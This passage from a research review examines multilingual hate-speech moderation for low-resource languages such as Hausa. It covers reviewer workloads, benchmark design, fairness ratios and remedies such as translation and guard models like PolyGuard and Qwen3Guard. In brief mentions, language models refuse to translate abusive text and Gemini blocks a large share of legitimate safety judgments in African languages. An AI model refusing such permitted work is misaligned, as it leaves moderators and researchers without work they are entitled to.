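The study closest to a low-resource case is *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), which covers tweets by people in Nigeria. About 77% of these were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin and 1% each in Hausa and Yoruba. The researchers trained a model on Nigerian tweets, including about 4,000 that annotators had labelled, and tested it on a random sample of 30,000 tweets. The model's average precision was 34%, compared with 4% for Perspective and 3% for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. One classifier trained on American posts labelled the Hausa phrase for "How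 are you" as hate speech, because one of the words looks like an antisemitic slur in English.

Reviewers who read the 1% of tweets ranked highest by the Nigerian model would find 60% of the hate. In 2023 that was 9,200 tweets a day, enough work for 19 reviewers reading 500 each. Reading the top 10% would take 184 reviewers, who would find 76%. The first few reviewers in a language therefore probably do far more good than later ones, as long as the ranking is decent.

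These figures are an uncertain measure of how much the local model improves the ranking, partly because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets. *HateDay* also found that the Nigerian model did much better than Perspective, but acknowledges that its definition of hate drew on the one used to train that model. When Tonneau and colleagues applied Twitter's own definition two years later, Perspective did better than the Nigerian model, though with an average precision of only 5%. A ranking that works well under one definition of hate may therefore give reviewers much more to read under another.

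### Why reviewers might fall behind

*CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, argues that platforms earn too little from each post to spend much on judging it, and that generative AI is worsening this problem because it can mass-produce posts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues more generally that if anyone can easily submit more material while the capacity to review it grows slowly, people will keep approving things but stop examining them properly. One of its examples is academic publishing. About one in twenty of the papers that reviewers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

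The best direct evidence of a backlog comes from Wikipedia. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how editors of the Korean edition began using an AI translation tool called WikiVault. Volunteers had previously been able to repair badly translated articles at group events. WikiVault increased the number of articles that needed checking without adding reviewers, and editors had to set up a category and a team for the backlog. One editor described publishing translations first and planning to review them later.

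Korean has plenty of text and many editors, so a smaller edition would presumably cope less well. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) found that 44 of 106 Swahili Wikipedia articles (41.5%) came from bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7% or less in most European editions. Machines contributed more to the Swahili articles, but people may have carefully corrected many of them. The audit also identified bots by their usernames, which is a rough method.

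Welsh volunteers had a better experience with a similar approach. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project that used AI to produce about 1,000 Wikipedia articles. Almost all needed small corrections, but producing and checking the articles took a fraction of the time that writing them would have. The Welsh editors had agreed to the plan before the main batch appeared, so the number of articles never exceeded what people were prepared to check. The Greenlandic edition had almost no speakers who could have done the same.

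Wikipedia is a poor model for estimating how much review social media needs. Ideally, someone checks every Wikipedia article, so twice as many articles means twice as much checking. A social media platform can leave most posts unreviewed, so the work created by extra posts depends on where the platform ranks them.

### Posts that add little work

Many AI-made posts are harmless, such as advertisements, translated news and birthday greetings. Doubling the posts in the earlier example required 128 reviewers only because the new posts were as likely as the old ones to rank near the top. If 0.5% of the extra million scored high enough for review, the platform would need 74 reviewers. But a classifier that works poorly in the language might not rank harmless posts so low. When researchers rewrote English texts in a mixture of Tamil and English, a classifier sent twice as many to human review.

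The extra posts may also go unseen. In the Twitter sample, 67% of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement with hate. The simulation's formula gives a post with no early engagement a priority of zero, however hateful it is, so an operator could publish 100,000 such posts without adding anything to the queue. Because engagement is concentrated in so few tweets, finding 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue, roughly twice as much as preventing 80% of the exposure.

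This approach is vulnerable to fake engagement. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts can have them like each other's posts, which moves the posts up the queue and may also make the platform show them to more people. Ten minutes is also too short to identify some posts that start slowly and spread later.

Platforms can also catch spam without understanding it. Of 147 scam tweets in the Twitter data, 83 were gone after five months, 78 of them because Twitter had suspended the account. In a comparison group of users with neutral tweets, the suspended accounts were typically 112 days old with 21 followers, while the others were almost three years old with about 400. Software can check an account's age and follower count just as easily whatever language the account uses.

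But such checks seemed to work better in some countries than in others. In the American sample, 27 of 30 scam tweets had disappeared, compared with 12 of 33 in Nigeria, 19 of 63 in Kenya and 15 of 66 in India. The samples are small, annotators often disagreed about what counted as a scam, and a few large spam networks could account for the American result. Still, a platform that is good at suspending spammers in the United States may be much worse at it in Kenya. These checks also would not stop a propagandist who posts AI-written text from an old account with a real following.

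### When AI does the reviewing

AI also makes review cheaper. In the worst case above, with 2,000,000 posts and a weak ranking, people have to read 200,000 posts a day. Suppose a stronger model reads those posts first and reliably clears nine out of ten. This would cost about $140 a day at the 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. People would then read 20,000 posts, which takes 40 reviewers instead of 400. Even at $2 an hour, the other 360 reviewers would cost nearly $5,800 a day.

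Whether this helps Hausa speakers depends on how reliably the second model can clear posts. Some closed models are good at recognising clearly dangerous chatbot requests in African languages, but posts are harder to judge. GPT-5.1's many false alarms on ordinary tweets suggest that a second model might clear far fewer than nine out of ten. Current models may do better, but that would need testing on representative posts in these languages.

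If a platform lets the model decide alone, as Meta increasingly does, the number of mistakes grows with the number of posts. A classifier that wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts removes about 10,000 a day out of 1,000,000, and 20,000 if the volume doubles. If one author in ten appeals, those 20,000 removals lead to 2,000 appeals, enough work for four reviewers. If the classifier wrongly removed 10% instead, the platform would need 40 reviewers for appeals alone. Automation can therefore bring back some of the work it was meant to save, or leave people without a real appeal.

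Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. A reviewer who misunderstands a slang word misjudges some of the 500 posts they read that day, and a colleague may correct them, whereas a model may misjudge the word in every post that contains it. Tonneau and colleagues argue that removing people from review leaves more hate online and takes down more legitimate speech. They recommend using AI only to rank posts.

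### When the gap widens

The table applies the formula to a language with 64 reviewers, each handling 500 posts a day. The number of posts doubles from each row to the next.

| What else changes | Share of posts read | Reviewers needed | Effect on the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, before the doubling | 3.2% | 64 | None |
| The ranking gets worse | 10% | 400 | Widens sharply |
| Nothing | 3.2% | 128 | Widens |
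| Few of the new posts rank highly | 1.85% | 74 | Widens slightly |
| A better model halves the share to read | 1.6% | 64 | Stays level |
| A much better model | 1% | 40 | Narrows |

More posts therefore widen the shortage only if the share that reviewers have to read falls by less than the volume grows, and the platform doesn't hire enough people to make up the difference. If a platform dismisses reviewers because it expects the last row to apply, but one of the other rows applies instead, it ends up worse off than if it had kept them.

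The shortage of reviewers in Hausa can grow without Hausa falling further behind English. If AI doubled the number of posts in both languages and nothing else changed, both would need twice as many reviewers and the ratio between them would stay the same. The gap grows if better models improve the ranking in English but not in Hausa, or if the platform hires only in English. This could happen even if AI generated far more text in English. The gap could also shrink, because English has had decent tools for years, while a new model that handles Hausa well might replace a very poor ranking.

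The gap between generation and review is probably most likely to widen in languages such as Wolof, where models can write passable text but there is little data for training classifiers and few people work as reviewers. It is most likely to narrow where current models already understand the language well and the platform keeps some reviewers to check them. Swahili may be such a case, at least for text.

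Only the last term in the formula, the number of posts a reviewer can handle, is reasonably well known. Platforms don't publish daily posts by language, and the Kenyan and Nigerian counts date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers could still collect tweets on a large scale. No one has measured the share of posts that reviewers must read on a random sample in Hausa, Amharic or Quechua. It is also unclear how many posts in these languages AI now writes, how many people see them, and how many reviewers remain to read them.

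## How should differences between languages be measured?

A classifier's score can depend more on the test than on the language. In one comparison, hate-speech classifiers scored 87% on sentences researchers had written and 9% on random tweets. Researchers can compare languages by translating an English test, having native speakers write one, or labeling a random sample of real posts.

### Translated tests

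Testing a chatbot with translated text is quick and inexpensive. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that took about two hours on a consumer computer, using one free model to translate the text and a small guard model to label the chatbot's answers. The test found that 24% of answers to one type of Yoruba prompt were unsafe, but only six answers were labelled unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker had checked them. That implies a sample of about 25 prompts, so even if every label was right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 43%.

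Having people check the translations costs more but is still affordable. Professional translators proofread the roughly 28,000 prompts in *All Languages Matter* (2023) for $3,000, or about 11 cents each. All ten of its languages have enough professional translators, which may not be true of Oromo or Wolof.

Using unchecked translations is risky. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 71% of a language model's Bengali translations of safety prompts and 36% of its Malay ones. When models also assessed and revised the translations in light of the test's purpose, the error rates fell to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay.

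Researchers can also look for faulty items in the results. Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbots refused dangerous requests in ten languages, and modelled the chance of a safe answer as depending on:

(model's general safety + its adjustment for the language) − (prompt's difficulty in English + language's general difficulty + extra difficulty of this prompt in this language)

If a prompt is far harder in Thai than the other terms predict, someone should check the Thai wording. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the last term, but severe mistranslations caused some of its most extreme values. Bad translations may therefore distort the results for individual prompts more than overall averages, at least in a test that people have already checked.

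A translated test can carry over the original test's idea of harm, so *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) draws up 25 types of harm for each country from that country's institutions, platforms and laws. A translated test can also overstate the performance of a model trained on translations. *CREST* (2025) used machine-translated text in both the training and the non-English tests of its guard model, which did comparatively badly on a benchmark of naturally collected text.

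Translated tests are most useful for checking whether a classifier treats the same content the same way in two languages. They are much weaker evidence of how well it handles text people write in those languages.

### Tests written by native speakers

For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers write short hateful and harmless statements in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The writers started from an English test but changed the idioms, slurs and target groups. For example, only the Hindi version covers lower-caste people. Software generated most of the 36,582 cases by inserting the names of seven groups into templates such as "I hate [group]". More than 120 annotators then checked the cases, with three people judging each one.

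Such a test can show which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong. One classifier, trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, had a macro-F1 of 85 on Spanish tweets set aside from its training data but only 70 on the Spanish test cases. It missed 57% of the Spanish statements that used slurs. It also flagged as hateful 90% of the Arabic statements that denounced hate by referring to it directly.

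The test provides little information about a classifier's precision on a platform, because about 70% of its cases are hateful. The cases average eight or nine words and do not include the surrounding conversation. The types of case are based partly on interviews with campaigners in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Because the cases in different languages are not translations of each other, a low score in Polish could mean that the classifier is bad at Polish or that the Polish cases are harder.

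Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that only eight relied entirely on native speakers. Another 25 mixed methods, as Azime and colleagues did when they had native speakers correct and label machine translations of model-written prompts. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused mainly on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that tested general abilities. Researchers therefore have ways to collect native text in these languages but have seldom used them to test safety.

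A test built from native text can still miss harmful content that a model misses. Ning and colleagues collected posts from forums and social media but used two guard models to pick out the harmful ones. If those models don't recognise a Bengali insult, it may never enter the test.

### Random samples of real posts

A random sample shows how common harm is and how often a classifier would be wrong in practice. Tonneau and colleagues ran the same classifiers on three kinds of data. The classifiers' average precision was 40% on existing hate-speech datasets, 87.2% on the test cases written for HateCheck and 9.4% on random tweets.

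Much of that difference arises because hateful content is far more common in the written cases than in the tweets. A random ranking would score roughly 70% on the written cases but only 0.7% on the tweets. The classifiers therefore scored about 13 times as high as a random ranking on the tweets, but only about 25% higher on the written cases. The 9.4% is still the more useful figure for platforms, because their reviewers would have to search through real posts, most of which are harmless.

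Random samples are expensive to label because harmful posts are rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* needed 36 annotators, paid between $5 and $24 an hour, to produce 1.6 million labels, but its random samples contained few hateful tweets, including only 32 in Portuguese. At the average prevalence of 0.29%, finding 200 hateful posts requires reading about 69,000. If three people label each post, each working at 100 posts an hour, that takes about 2,070 hours and, at those rates of pay, costs between $10,000 and $50,000 per language.

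Researchers could reduce the cost by labelling all the posts that a classifier ranks highly and only a small random share of the rest, then weighting the results. But the sample would then contain few hateful posts that the classifier missed, so the estimated miss rate would be very uncertain.

Random samples also have gaps. The Twitter study covered only a single day and missed anything the platform removed in the first ten minutes. It also relied on Twitter's own software to identify each tweet's language. In a language where such software is unreliable, the sample may leave out much of the code-switching that makes moderation hard.

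For a language such as Hausa, testing should probably start with a few hundred test cases written by native speakers, which cost little and are enough to expose a very weak classifier. A platform should add a random sample of posts before it lets software remove any without human review.

### Ratios that compare two languages

Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, propose two ways to compare a language with English. The first is the F1 parity ratio:

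F1 parity ratio = F1 in the language ÷ F1 in English

The second, the equalised-odds ratio, compares recall and the false positive rate separately. For each, the lower of the two languages' figures is divided by the higher, and the worse result counts:

equalised-odds ratio = the smaller of (lower recall ÷ higher recall) and (lower false positive rate ÷ higher false positive rate)

A value of 1 means both rates are the same in the two languages. The table gives hypothetical results for one classifier on 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts in each language.

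| | English | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts missed | 100 (20%) | 20 (4%) | 150 (30%) |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 (20%) | 220 (44%) | 25 (5%) |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 parity ratio | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equalised-odds ratio | – | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Hausa speakers would lose nearly half of their harmless posts, and Swahili speakers would see far more of the harmful ones, even though all three languages appear to get equal service when measured by the F1 parity ratio.

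The equalised-odds ratio reflects both differences but doesn't show which language's users are worse off. The Swahili figure is low because the classifier has a lower false positive rate in Swahili than in English. The ratio also exaggerates differences between tiny rates, since false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.4% would also give 0.25. A classifier that is equally bad in two languages scores 1 on both ratios, the best possible result. The two error rates are more informative than either ratio.

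### Harmless look-alikes and implicit hate

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of both kinds of error across languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston argue that moderation software judges posts by their vocabulary instead of by what the posts do. To test this, they took from the English HateCheck and its ten multilingual versions harmless statements that look like hate and implicit hate that contains no slurs or swearing.

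They ran five freely available systems on these cases: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. For each language, they used AUC to measure how well each system ranked implicit hate above the harmless look-alikes. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of two shares: the hateful cases a person labelled correctly and the harmless cases they labelled correctly. Chance is 0.5 on both measures. The comparison slightly favours the software, because AUC scores a whole ranking while a person has to make a yes-or-no decision.

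| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Software fell reliably short of native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language tested. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators themselves labelled 55% of the harmless examples that resembled hateful ones as hateful. Those three results therefore reflect disputed test cases more than good software.

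In nine of the languages, the two larger guard models did much better than the small one, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. They were only slightly better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29 with the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 with PolyGuard. A buyer who looked only at the average AUC would not see this wider gap.

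Romanised Hindi also shows why false positives alone can mislead:

| System | Harmless flagged, English | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Implicit hate missed, English | Implicit hate missed, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 77.1% |
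| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 40.0% |

The word list's Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the test is in Latin letters, so the list couldn't match anything. It never flagged a harmless Hindi statement, but it also missed all the hateful ones. The three guard models each had their lowest false positive rate and their highest miss rate in Hindi. If a company published only false positive rates, Hindi speakers would appear to get the best service.

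The study is limited as evidence about low-resource languages because none of its eleven languages is strictly low-resource, and the differences could well be larger in Hausa or Quechua. The guard models are also built to judge requests to a chatbot under broad safety rules, whereas the annotators had a specific definition of hate speech. This mismatch makes the models' shortfall against native speakers hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the same models did so much worse in Arabic than in Polish. Harder cases in Arabic may explain part of that gap, since annotators also did worse on them.

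The paper's three authors also have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Two co-founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises the company. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they have released their code and the results for each case, so others can check the figures.

### Gaps that appear by chance

A natural way to summarise such results is to subtract the best language's error rate from the worst one's. But this produces a gap even when a classifier serves every language equally well. Suppose that its true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and that researchers test 100 cases in each. Chance will make the measured rate a little too high in some languages and too low in others. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

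standard error = √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of cases) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 3 percentage points

The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are, on average, about 3.1 standard errors apart. The expected gap is therefore about 9.2 points even when no language is worse off than any other. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this gap for different numbers of languages and cases. The table shows the average gap in percentage points when the true error rate is 10% in every language.

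| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Adding languages makes the problem worse, so expanding a test from five languages to twenty may appear to reveal new inequality when it has only added noise.

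The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, doesn't work for the gap between the languages with the best and worst results. It repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and recalculates the figure. In the simulations, the usual 95% interval never included the true gap when that gap was zero, and included it only 64–76% of the time when it was 10 points.

A permutation test is a better way to judge whether a gap between languages is due to chance. Researchers shuffle the results among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, and calculate the gap again. They repeat this thousands of times. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect from chance alone, and the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one shows how often chance would produce a gap that large. If many cases come from the same template, researchers have to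 keep those cases together when they shuffle, because a classifier that misreads a sentence with one group name will probably misread it with the others.

For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap between languages in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so this difference is real. The gap in flagged look-alikes was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. The results for PolyGuard were similar, with a gap of 12.3 points in flagged look-alikes and 12.6 expected.

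This weakens Sabadin and colleagues' conclusion that PolyGuard both flags more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language tested and misses unusually many hateful ones. The finding about missed hateful statements is well supported, but Arabic's top rank for false positives could be due to chance.

An alternative is to measure how much the error rates vary across all the languages, instead of looking only at the two extremes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance inflates this too, but by an amount that researchers can calculate:

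expected variance = true variance + average of the squared standard errors

In the example with ten languages, the expected variance is 9 squared percentage points, all of it noise. Subtracting the second term removes this noise. A bootstrap adds more sampling noise, which researchers also have to correct for. When Lum and colleagues applied their correction to an income dataset, group differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

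Researchers need about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% rather than the usual 10%. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language. Researchers need these numbers of harmful cases to compare miss rates, and as many harmless ones to compare false positive rates. A ten-language test of both therefore needs at least 4,000 cases, or 16,000 to detect the smaller difference.

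Reusing templates also widens the gap between languages expected by chance. The implicit hate cases in each language came from only about 20 templates, which made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases. The roughly 140 cases per language therefore provided only as much information as about 50 independent ones. Writing more templates would have reduced the expected gap more than inserting more group names into the existing ones.

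### Measuring deployed systems

Tests like these leave out a platform's reviewers, ranking algorithm and private data, so they can't show how well the platform protects people. Measures of a deployed system can show this, but each has its own problems.

Mukherjee and Mathew suggest dividing the success rate of appeals in a low-resource language by the rate in English. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 English posts and 3,000 Hausa ones. English speakers file 1,200 appeals and win 240, while Hausa speakers file 1,000 and win 200. The success rate is 20% in both languages, so the ratio is 1, indicating no difference. But if every successful appeal reversed a wrongful removal, the platform corrected 24% of its English mistakes and only 7% of its Hausa ones.

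To interpret appeals, outsiders would need the number of removals, appeals and restored posts in each language. They would also need independent speakers of each language to review a random sample of removed posts, including those that were never appealed. This review would be more useful than the appeal rate because it would measure the accuracy of removals directly.

Prevalence covers the harm that a platform fails to remove, but it depends heavily on how harm is defined. Tonneau and colleagues classed 1.0% of German tweets as hateful when their definition included attacks on political groups. Under Twitter's own rules, which did not cover such attacks, the later study found 0.25% for the same day. Prevalence also varies with what people post. The earlier study found that 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.2% from Kenya, but this doesn't show that Twitter moderated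 tweets from India less well.

Platforms would have to publish the prevalence of harmful posts in each language, along with the sample size and how often labellers agreed. The samples would also have to be large. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views were of harmful posts, the true prevalence could be from 0.13% to 0.31%, so a 50% rise from one quarter to the next might be due to chance.

User exposure, the number of times people see harmful posts, is the measure closest to the harm. A removal rate counts a post that nobody saw the same as one that reached a million people. In the Twitter study, the hateful tweets with the most early engagement were, if anything, the least likely to disappear. But early engagement doesn't count people who read a post without reacting, and the researchers had no view counts. They also couldn't tell whether Twitter had shown a tweet to fewer people, or whether it was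 Twitter or the author who had deleted a missing tweet.

Measuring exposure properly requires view counts over time for a random sample of posts in each language, the time and reason for each removal, and a record of any limits the platform placed on posts' reach. Platforms hold this data, but for languages with few or no reviewers they would first have to hire people who can label the posts. Reports on exposure should include the accuracy of removals, because a platform could nearly eliminate exposure to hate in Hausa by deleting most Hausa posts.

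## Which technical remedies have been tried, and how well did they work?

Most remedies rely on tools or data from better-resourced languages. A developer can translate posts into English, translate English training data into other languages, or train a classifier in a few languages and apply it to others. These methods have raised test scores, but mostly in languages with far more text than Hausa or Quechua. Researchers have also trained models on African-language examples and built systems that look up local rules or explanations. There is no published evidence yet that any of these remedies has improved moderation on a platform.

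### Translating posts into English

One remedy uses translation software to turn a post into English, then scores the result with an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared this method with classifying posts in their original language, across 17 languages including Amharic, Tamil and Telugu. People wrote and labelled all the test posts.

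The best translation system had a higher AUC than the competing classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the classifier had been trained on a different kind of text from the test posts, but in only three of seven when it had been trained on the same kind. Translation is therefore a reasonable stopgap where no suitable classifier exists.

The first result makes translation look slightly better than it is, because the researchers compared the best score with translation to the best score without it, and they had more combinations of translator and classifier to choose from than classifiers alone. Still, when they used the same classifier with and without translation, scores were better with translation in 12 of 16 languages.

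Translation helped less in languages with less available text, where translations also tend to be worse. On translated text, conventional classifiers did better than a general-purpose language model in six of seven low-resource languages, though this may not hold for newer models.

Language models also sometimes refuse to translate abusive text. Additional training on translation reduced these refusals but could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages. Azime and colleagues had a similar problem when they used AI models to judge chatbots' answers. With unsafe prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked or failed to complete 36% of judgments in African languages, compared with 5% in English. GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost all of them, so a platform could avoid the problem by testing several models in the language before choosing one.

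### Training on translated examples

Translating the training data instead lets the finished classifier read posts directly. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 fairly well-resourced languages. About 1.47 million came from an English safety dataset and its machine translations, and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. AI models labelled the English examples, and the researchers copied those labels to the translations.

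For each of the 16 languages other than English, proficient speakers checked 50 examples. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions almost always matched. But individual annotators often disagreed about what was harmful. Their agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

On its developers' own test, PolyGuard had an F1 of 87 for detecting harmful requests, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3. It averaged 75 on a set of outside tests, where the best competitor averaged 71. On one English test, its F1 fell from 94 to 89 when the requests mixed several languages.

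The translated examples may have helped less than one would expect from their number. When trained only on the real conversations, the two larger PolyGuard models did at least as well on the outside tests as they did with the translated examples included, but much worse on the researchers' own translated test. Removing poor translations from the training data did not consistently help.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), but its safety training covered far fewer. Nearly half of the 1.19 million examples were in Chinese or English, and the developers used translation software to add 15 other languages. Only 5.6% of the examples, about 67,000, were in languages outside the 13 most common. For most of the 119 languages, Qwen3Guard therefore seems to depend on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned from ordinary text.

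Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, while loose mode counts them as safe. The table shows F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
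| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

Switching to loose mode lowers the score by 17 points in English and 40 in the other 30 languages. The developers' headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, but a company has to choose one in advance. If it chose loose mode because of complaints about over-blocking in English, it could lose much of its protection in the other languages.

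Good results on RTP-LX also did not carry over to African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard 8B on conversations with chatbots, keeping the rules in English throughout. Its F1 fell from 64 when the conversations were in English to 30 when they were in African languages. Qwen3Guard does not use the rules it was scored against, but that doesn't obviously explain the drop.

### Borrowing from related languages

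*CREST* tries to detect unsafe text in 100 languages with training data in 13. Its developers translated a set of prompts into all 100 and ran them through XLM-R, a multilingual language model that represents each text as a list of numbers. They averaged these lists for each language and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They chose one or two well-supported languages from each group, including Hindi, Swahili and Filipino, translated 30,000 English safety examples into them, and trained XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe.

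CREST's developers tested its larger version in 11 languages that were not in the safety training data. Average F1 ranged from 83 in Icelandic to 86 in Javanese, with 84 in Hausa and 86 in English. They did not test a competing guard model in these languages, so the gain over a baseline is unknown. In five European languages, CREST did about as well as the smallest PolyGuard model.

Training a classifier on a language from the same group helped in one case and made little difference in another. In six languages from the Indian group, a classifier trained on Hindi scored 86, compared with 83 for one trained on Chinese. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version scored less than a point higher than the Hindi one. For Sindhi, training on Hindi worked slightly better than training on Sindhi itself. But the Sindhi training data was translated from the same English examples,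 so posts written by Sindhi speakers might still be useful.

Results on real posts are less encouraging. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained Llama 3 8B on human-labelled hate speech in 14 languages, first separately and then in combinations. The table shows macro-F1 for six of the languages. Each group in the last row includes the language tested and consists of languages whose classifiers had worked well on one another's posts.

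| Training data | Persian | Malay | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language itself | 80 | 78 | 79 | 85 | 85 | 96 |
| All 14 languages together | 64 | 62 | 66 | 73 | 88 | 98 |
| Its group | 83 | 80 | 83 | 90 | 90 | 97 |

Pooling training data from all the languages raised scores for English but badly lowered them for Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi. Using equal amounts of data from each language reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Training on groups of languages raised scores by an average of 2.9 points across the 14 languages, based on the individual results, although the paper's text gives 5.6. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the groups after seeing how each classifier did on the test posts.

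Results varied much more when a classifier had no training data in the target language. One trained on Urdu scored 85 in Hindi, the same as one trained on Hindi, while one trained on Chinese scored only 38 in Arabic. CREST's scores may be more even because its tests contain the same requests in every language. In real posts, the insults, the targets and what annotators consider hateful vary by language.

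None of the 14 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa. A developer working on Hausa should probably compare a few small groups of languages before relying on a model that covers 100.

### Models trained on AfriGuard

Azime and colleagues trained several models on their labelled African-language prompts. Two are classifiers based on AfroXLMR, a 270-million-parameter language model adapted to African languages. One classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and the other identifies the type of harm. The training data also included AI-written English prompts about 40 African countries.

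The researchers describe these classifiers as competitive with models up to 30 times larger. Their main comparison is with the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which did little better than guessing in the African languages. The result shows that a small model can be useful with suitable training data, but not that it can replace the best large models.

A refusal detector classifies whether a chatbot declined a request. It scored above 90 F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The existing detector had not been trained specifically on African languages and could process only 512 tokens, so it may have missed the end of longer answers.

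The new detector's score may overstate how well it detects refusals. Its input includes the user's prompt as well as the answer, and in the training and test data every unsafe prompt is paired with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. A model could therefore score well by classifying the prompt alone. It might then miss the most important case, reporting a refusal when a chatbot had complied with a dangerous request in Hausa. Testing it on unsafe prompts with harmful answers would show whether this happens.

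The researchers also fine-tuned general-purpose models in two ways. Plain training used only prompts and suitable answers, while structured training taught the model to state whether the prompt was safe and name the type of harm before answering. Plain training raised the F1 score of Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, from 75.5 to 86.8 on safe and unsafe prompts in African languages, and structured training raised it to 86.4.

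The results for AfriqueQwen3.5 4B were mixed. Plain training raised its F1 on the English versions of the prompts from 41.8 to 82.0 but made it worse at identifying the type of harm. Structured training made it better at identifying the type of harm but improved F1 less. It also worsened the model's answers in African languages. Their safety rating from GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted as judge, fell from 51 to 39 out of 100, and their language rating fell from 39 to 19. Plain training raised these ratings to 74 and 55 but lowered the rating for cultural understanding from 58 to 48.

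A developer therefore has to test every task the model will perform. Suppose a company uses the harm category to decide whether a prompt goes to a suicide-prevention team or a fraud team. Even if the model gets better at detecting unsafe prompts, more of them could go to the wrong team.

The test scenarios were new to the models, but one AI model had written both the training and test prompts in the same style. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with that style, and might disappear with real users.

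### Models that read local rules

A policy-reading model receives written rules along with the text it judges. A Kenyan organisation could, for example, add a rule about a local election slur without training a new model. DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard work this way, and general-purpose models can too.

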